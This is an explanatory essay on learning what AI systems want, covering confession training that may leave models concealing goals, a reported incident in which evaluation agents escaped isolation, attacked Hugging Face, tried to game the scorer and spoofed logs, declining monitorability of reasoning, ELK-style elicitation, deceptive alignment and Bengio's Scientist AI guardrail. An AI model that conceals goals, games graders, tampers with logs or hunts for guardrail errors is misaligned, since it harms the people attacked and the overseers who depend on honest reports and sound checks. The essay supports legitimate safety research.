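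The method mostly failed on the models trained with KTO, which confessed in 0.3% of replies, while their students confessed in 7%. KTO may have taught the models to conceal better, or it may have damaged their knowledge of what they do. Prasanna and colleagues had the models continue the opening of a confession and used a tool that translates internal activity into words. The tool's output named the hidden behaviour 32–41% of the time for the models with the weaker training and 5–6% for the KTO models, though both kinds still showed their behaviours. The researchers therefore lean towards damaged knowledge as the explanation, but they don't rule out better concealment.

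If they are right, developers who penalize a model for admitting to a goal may end up with a model that still acts on the goal but can no longer report it. ELK would then have less to elicit, because premise 2 would have become false during training.

Prasanna and colleagues also point out that how a model acquires a behaviour affects whether it can describe it. Before any training against confession, the AuditBench models that had learned from documents readily described their behaviours, while those that had learned from example conversations rarely did. Examples can be enough, since other models have described dispositions learned from examples alone, such as a taste for risk. But the documents describe the behaviour in plain English, and a model that has read them can repeat the description. The students never saw the documents, but they learned to imitate a model that had, so they may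 have inherited the description. A goal that a model picks up from reward would come without a description, so the lower confession rates may be the better guide to how often a model would disclose such a goal.

### Rewarding confessions directly

Developers can also train models to confess. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) summarizes a method by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) in which a model gives its main answer and then a separate report on it. The report earns a reward for honesty, independently of the answer. A model that cut corners can therefore still gain by admitting it, which removes one motive for lying.

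Rewarding honest reports still requires a way to tell them from dishonest ones. If the model skipped a test or ignored an instruction, the record of its actions may be enough. But labels for reports about its motives are as scarce as before, and a judge would tend to reward the most believable motive.

### A motive that nobody had planted

Investigators got a real case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The agents should have been working in isolation but found a way to communicate. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack.

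METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the behavior of AI agents in August. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to a passage reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had recorded the agents' motive beforehand, so there was no known answer against which to check an explanation of it.

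The Decoder described OpenAI's first account as one in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR thought instead that the agents mainly seemed to want to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The agents' conduct fits that reading. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. An agent in that position needs to know what the scorer will accept more than it needs the answers. The agents' messages are also better evidence than answers to an investigator would be, because the agents wrote them to coordinate with one another, and misleading messages would have made that harder.

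The record was not entirely trustworthy, because the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. METR was suitably cautious in referring to what seemed to be the primary motive.

Even if METR was right, it identified the agents' immediate aim but not the goal behind it. The agents may have wanted to understand the scorer to get a high score, to finish the task as they understood it, or because training had made them habitually probe whatever graded them. All three would have produced much the same messages. About 500 of the agents that used the board also stayed out of the attack, so the motive did not lead every agent that could have attacked to do so. One way to learn more would be to rerun the evaluation in a properly sealed environment, tell some agents how the scorer works, and see whether they lose interest in attacking. According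 to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents in this depth, examining the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment gave rise to those motives.

### What developers rely on

Much of the evidence in a case like this is text that the agents wrote while they worked. A model's written reasoning is also a kind of self-report, though the model writes it to complete the task rather than to answer a question about its goals. Smith and colleagues could assume that a model's plans would usually appear in this reasoning, and they considered labels based on it sound for the models of 2025.

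OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, weakens that assumption. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws first among the things to know about it. Motive comes up less directly, through monitorability, which is how much overseers can learn from the model's reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. For most output lengths, Astra's reasoning was significantly less informative to a monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack also quotes someone who is "deeply worried" by the trend and calls such monitoring a core part of safety against misalignment.

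The card also includes alignment evaluations, some of which OpenAI (2026) updated within three weeks of the release. Evaluations can show how a model behaves in the situations the testers thought of. A model's written reasoning was the main source of evidence about why it behaved that way, and Astra's provides less of that evidence. OpenAI considers Astra its most dangerous model yet in cybersecurity.

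## Asking about outcomes instead of goals

People who want to keep an AI from losing their diamond may not need to know its goals. If they can find out what each plan would lead to, they can reject the harmful ones whatever the AI's reasons for proposing them. Christiano and colleagues take this position in the ELK report, where they ask about objective properties of the outside world, such as whether a camera shows what is really in the room, rather than what the AI is "trying" to do. They argue that evaluators who had honest answers to such questions would not need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state.

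### Narrow elicitation

Of the clear, familiar questions that narrow elicitation allows, Christiano and colleagues care most about why the people in a predicted future look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the cameras might be pointing at a film, or the people might be actors trained to look happy. Or the original people might still be there, but with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

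Each of these alternatives looks normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way. A film could show anything, so if it shows people going about their day, somebody chose that film. The AI can say that the people look safe by chance, or for reasons the questioner would not understand, as long as it does not falsely give the ordinary explanation.

Asking about causes also helps when a description is ambiguous. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one atom by atom, people may disagree about whether the result is a strawberry, and narrow elicitation does not require settling this. But they can ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one did not grow on a plant, so this explanation fails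 at the first step.

We can ask an AI system about outcomes, such as whether people are safe, without deciding what "wanting" means in a machine. Getting truthful answers still requires a solution to ELK, since a human simulator, which answers as a human observer would, would say people are safe if convincing faked footage showed them safe.

### Choosing actions by delegation

Honest answers to narrow questions do not show which plan is best. The question "How good are the consequences of this plan?" is far outside narrow elicitation, and the consequences may include things that nobody yet has the concepts to judge. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that people judge only the next 24 hours and leave later judgements to their future selves.

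Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock its owner's door tonight. Each choice leads to a different version of the owner tomorrow. She asks plain questions about both versions, such as whether they had enough to eat and whether anyone hurt them, and picks the one to whom she would rather hand over further decisions. She could also pick someone else, if she expects to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. The AI then predicts whom that delegate would pick for the following day. With $H_0$ for the owner today, this produces a chain

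$$H_0 \to H_1 \to H_2 \to \dots \to H_{\text{limit}},$$

in which each person chooses the next from all the possible futures the AI is considering. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

Ten years of daily delegation would make a chain of about 3,650 people, and the later ones may have learned enough to judge what today's owner cannot. The AI could not predict their opinions in detail, but Christiano and his co-authors hope it would not need to, because nearly any future owner would want it to have kept people safe and gathered resources they could use as they saw fit. An AI that sought power for itself would have to reason similarly about resources for its future copies.

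Small errors could accumulate along the chain. If each daily handover had an independent 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake, only about 2.6% of ten-year chains would avoid one. The authors accept this kind of risk because people already face it. People's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, with or without an AI.

### Harm that the questions miss

Suppose a plan would bring several comfortable years and then a disaster. Questions about the next day would reveal nothing wrong, whether asked today or on any of the next thousand days. Eventually a delegate would find that the situation was bad and that the AI could no longer fix it, and would wish the AI had acted differently years before. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to take that predicted regret into account now, but say that this adds significant complications. This approach also works only if the AI foresees the disaster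 and someone is left to regret it.

Other harms involve things that people have no way to ask about. In one of the report's examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. Alice expected no explanation beyond randomness, so the authors accept "randomness" as an answer. That is harmless for a single number. But if the machines slowly changed what Bob wanted, "randomness" might be just as acceptable at every step. Overseers who knew that someone had built the machines to change Bob's values would at least know there was something to look for.

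### Influence that looks harmless at every step

The marketer's advertisement that turns a viewer into a maker of paperclips is a bigger problem for delegation than an ordinary missed harm. Narrow elicitation would not reveal the manipulation, and the AI would count it as a success because the last delegate in the viewer's chain likes paperclips.

The remedy that Christiano and colleagues propose is to compare the viewer with versions of herself who saw other advertisements. Before she sees any of them, she has no strong preference about which one she watches, so she would be about equally willing to delegate to each version. If there are $N$ versions and version $i$ gives outcome $o$ a score of $U_i(o)$, the AI could use the average,

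$$\bar U(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i(o).$$

If one version in a thousand gives a world full of paperclips a score of 1 and the others give it 0, the average is 0.001. Nobody has to notice the manipulation or understand how it works. The method relies on such influence being rare unless someone deliberately selects for it.

But good influences can be rare too. The report gives a hypothetical case in which people keep their judgement in the air they evolved to breathe but slowly lose it in most other mixtures. An average over possible atmospheres would then favour the people who had lost their judgement. The report proposes correcting for this by giving more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. That might help with air, but it is less clear what it implies for a rare and sound argument that changes someone's mind. The AI would also have to work out what an adversary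 could have done instead, and according to the report, getting it to answer such questions may require more than ELK.

The AI might manipulate people itself, since it could be easier to make future people pleased with the result than to serve them well. The report proposes having each possible world judged by someone who does not live in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please.

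If we leave out questions about goals, we can't ask "Did anyone choose this advertisement to change what I value?", a short question that an AI could probably answer if it understood the marketer. Christiano and his co-authors consider a more ambitious form of ELK that would reveal whether something we disapprove of had influenced a decision, but they doubt that their approaches could achieve it.

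### What a system will do and what it wants

Even a delegation plan that worked as intended could produce a deceptively aligned system, one that behaves well only until deployment. If overseers had a separate, honest predictor, they could ask it "What will happen if we deploy this system?" or "What does this system want?"

To answer the question about deployment, the predictor may have to consider several goals $g$ that the system could have:

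$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{deploy}) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{deploy}, g).$$

Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance that the system's goal is to help, with a 0.1% risk of serious harm in that case, and a 10% chance that it is waiting to seize control, with a 50% risk. The total risk is about 5.1%. That is enough reason not to deploy the system, even though the overseers still do not know its goal. The forecast also includes accidents and misuse, which an honest account of the system's goal would leave out.

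A forecast reveals the goal only if the plausible goals would lead to different outcomes in the situation the overseers ask about. If the system would act against them only when a certain opportunity arose, and that had a 1% chance of happening in the next year, a one-year forecast might put the risk at no more than 1%. If they asked how likely the system would be to act against them once it had the opportunity, the answer might be close to 100%. But they would have to think of that opportunity before they could ask about it. An honest answer to "What does it want?" could alert them to a danger they had not imagined.

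A record of good behaviour may also not be enough to predict what a system will do in a new environment, as Bellot and colleagues' medical AI showed, so the predictor would probably have to examine the system's internals. If overseers asked the system itself the question about deployment, they would be relying on the honesty of a system they distrust.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, founded the non-profit LawZero to build a predictor that people could trust with such questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the proposed system Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world without preferring any outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the laws of physics, which make an apple fall the same way no matter who is asleep under the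 tree.

Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$ and gives a probability that $y$ is true. Training pushes this probability towards

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior that favours short explanations and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that someone who started from the prior should have after taking all the data into account.

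Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* described a "truthification" pipeline for producing these records, which the later papers call contextualization. The pipeline writes measurements, program outputs and proven theorems in a syntax reserved for facts, and records nearly everything else as something that a particular source said. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made this claim in 2025.

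During training, the Predictor has to model "X is true" as one possible reason why somebody wrote X, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. Suppose X has a 0.5 probability of being true, and an author would write it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Once the author has written X, the probability that X is true rises to 0.8. A second, independent author with the same probabilities would raise it to about 0.94, but one who merely copied the first would not raise it.

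Users can then ask either whether the diamond is in the vault or whether a person would say it is. A human simulator gives the same answer to both questions. Contextualization gives the Predictor a separate place for predictions of what people would say, in the hope that it will not use those predictions to answer questions of fact.

Contextualization also makes the Predictor less likely to imitate the goals of the people who wrote the text. A second requirement, consequence-invariance, is meant to keep it from acquiring goals through training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match so that his prediction comes true. To remove that incentive, the developers train the Predictor on fixed data and never reward it for the effects of its answers. They also cannot use those effects to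 choose between saved versions of the network.

Some forecasts still affect the outcomes they predict. A forecast that a bank will probably fail might start a run that makes it fail, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also come true. The proposed solution is to ask what would happen if the Predictor gave each possible answer. Separate code that people can inspect would then choose among the answers that would be accurate if given. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

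### Trustworthy answers without all the knowledge

In his talk, Bengio described the Predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that as data and computation increase, it becomes safe to trust its confident true and false labels. At worst, it labels as unknown something it could have worked out. This falls short of ARC's standard, because the Predictor may have a better answer than the one it gives. Bengio thinks it is enough for safety, because people can refuse any action that the Predictor does not confidently rate as low-risk.

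Future harm is uncertain, so the Predictor cannot call it true or false. Bengio proposes asking about its probability instead. The statement "The posterior probability of this harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false now, and with enough computation the Predictor could determine which.

The same Predictor acts as a guardrail on its own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that giving the user this figure would lead to harm. The system compares this with the risk if it gave no answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the comparison in log-odds and withhold the answer if

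$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of harm with the answer, $p_0$ is the probability without it, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers choose. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, and any lower threshold would block the answer.

The paper lists agents' intentions among the things nobody can observe directly, so the Predictor can generally give only a probability for them. If two goals explained a system's record equally well and were equally likely beforehand, an honest Predictor would give each the same probability. It could still estimate the risk of deploying the system by averaging over both goals, as in the 5.1% example.

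### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause more than a set level of harm even with its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, weighted by how likely each Predictor is under random initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share. At every step of training,

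$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

As an illustration, if the share were one in a trillion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in a billion. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, but the theorem does not establish their values.

The case for a small share is that the harms in question require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio compares this to the game of Go. If a player must find the right move about 100 times, and a random choice has a 1 in 100 chance of being right each time, the chance of winning at random is about $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. Specifying such a sequence takes about 664 bits of information.

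That calculation treats the moves as independent, but a Go program finds all of them with one procedure. Similarly, a Predictor that can forecast human schemers must already have some way to work out their plans, and a small change might be enough to put that to use. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this in their 2025 paper, arguing that ten extra bits of hidden agenda would make a theory about 1,000 times less likely under the prior, and that planning would use up computation the network needs for prediction. They expect elaborate agency to need many more than ten bits. But if most of the necessary machinery is already there for other reasons, agency could add much less complexity than the Go analogy suggests.

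### Whether "true" keeps its meaning

Asked at the talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the Predictor's unobserved variables might drift. He has arguments that it should not, but could not completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the Predictor uses words as an ordinary language model does. This test would detect a Predictor that had confused diamonds with eggs. It might not detect a human simulator for which "it is true that" had come to mean "careful experts would conclude that".

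The factual records do not settle the matter, because they mostly cover things people could verify, and Friedl and colleagues showed that rewarding true answers on such questions does not guarantee honesty on others. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact about the world can explain what many different sources say, so a Predictor under pressure to find short explanations should explain those statements by the facts rather than imitate the sources. They also expect the distinction between facts and claims to extend to new subjects, because new statements combine familiar parts of language. They present both as assumptions that need empirical support. Their paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm for it.

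The 2026 paper acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved" in this design. A separate component, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements relevant to a question, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them and uses these to reach its answer. This should expose reasoning that the system can put into words. But the network might hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements, or contain an optimizer that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The paper argues that a dangerous optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which is unlikely under the paper's theorem if its assumptions hold.

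Even a perfectly honest Predictor could underestimate the risk from a new hazard if the dataset contains little about it, because the guarantee is relative to what the data support.

### When the guardrail faces an agent

A practical objection is that a predictor that only answers questions will not replace the agents companies are building. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that, in the short term, a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails companies already put around agents they do not trust. When an agent proposed an action, the Predictor would estimate the chance of harm before the agent carried it out.

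People could also turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do and then doing it. Bengio accepts this but argues that such agency would come from code that people wrote and could inspect, and that those who want to avoid it can ask only about facts. However, factual questions can be hard to separate from planning. Someone could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to cure a disease, then carry out the one with the highest probability of success. Each question is factual, but together they amount to a search for a plan and carry the same risks as one.

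An untrusted agent may also search for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. A capable agent that tries enough plans could find even a few mistakes in the Predictor, much as the SmartVault's search could find ways to fool the camera. The 2025 paper says that more research is needed on whether a guardrail would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. Bengio's longer-term plan is to redesign the agents as well, so that they do not look for the guardrail's mistakes. Developers would then need some assurance about what those agents were trying to do.
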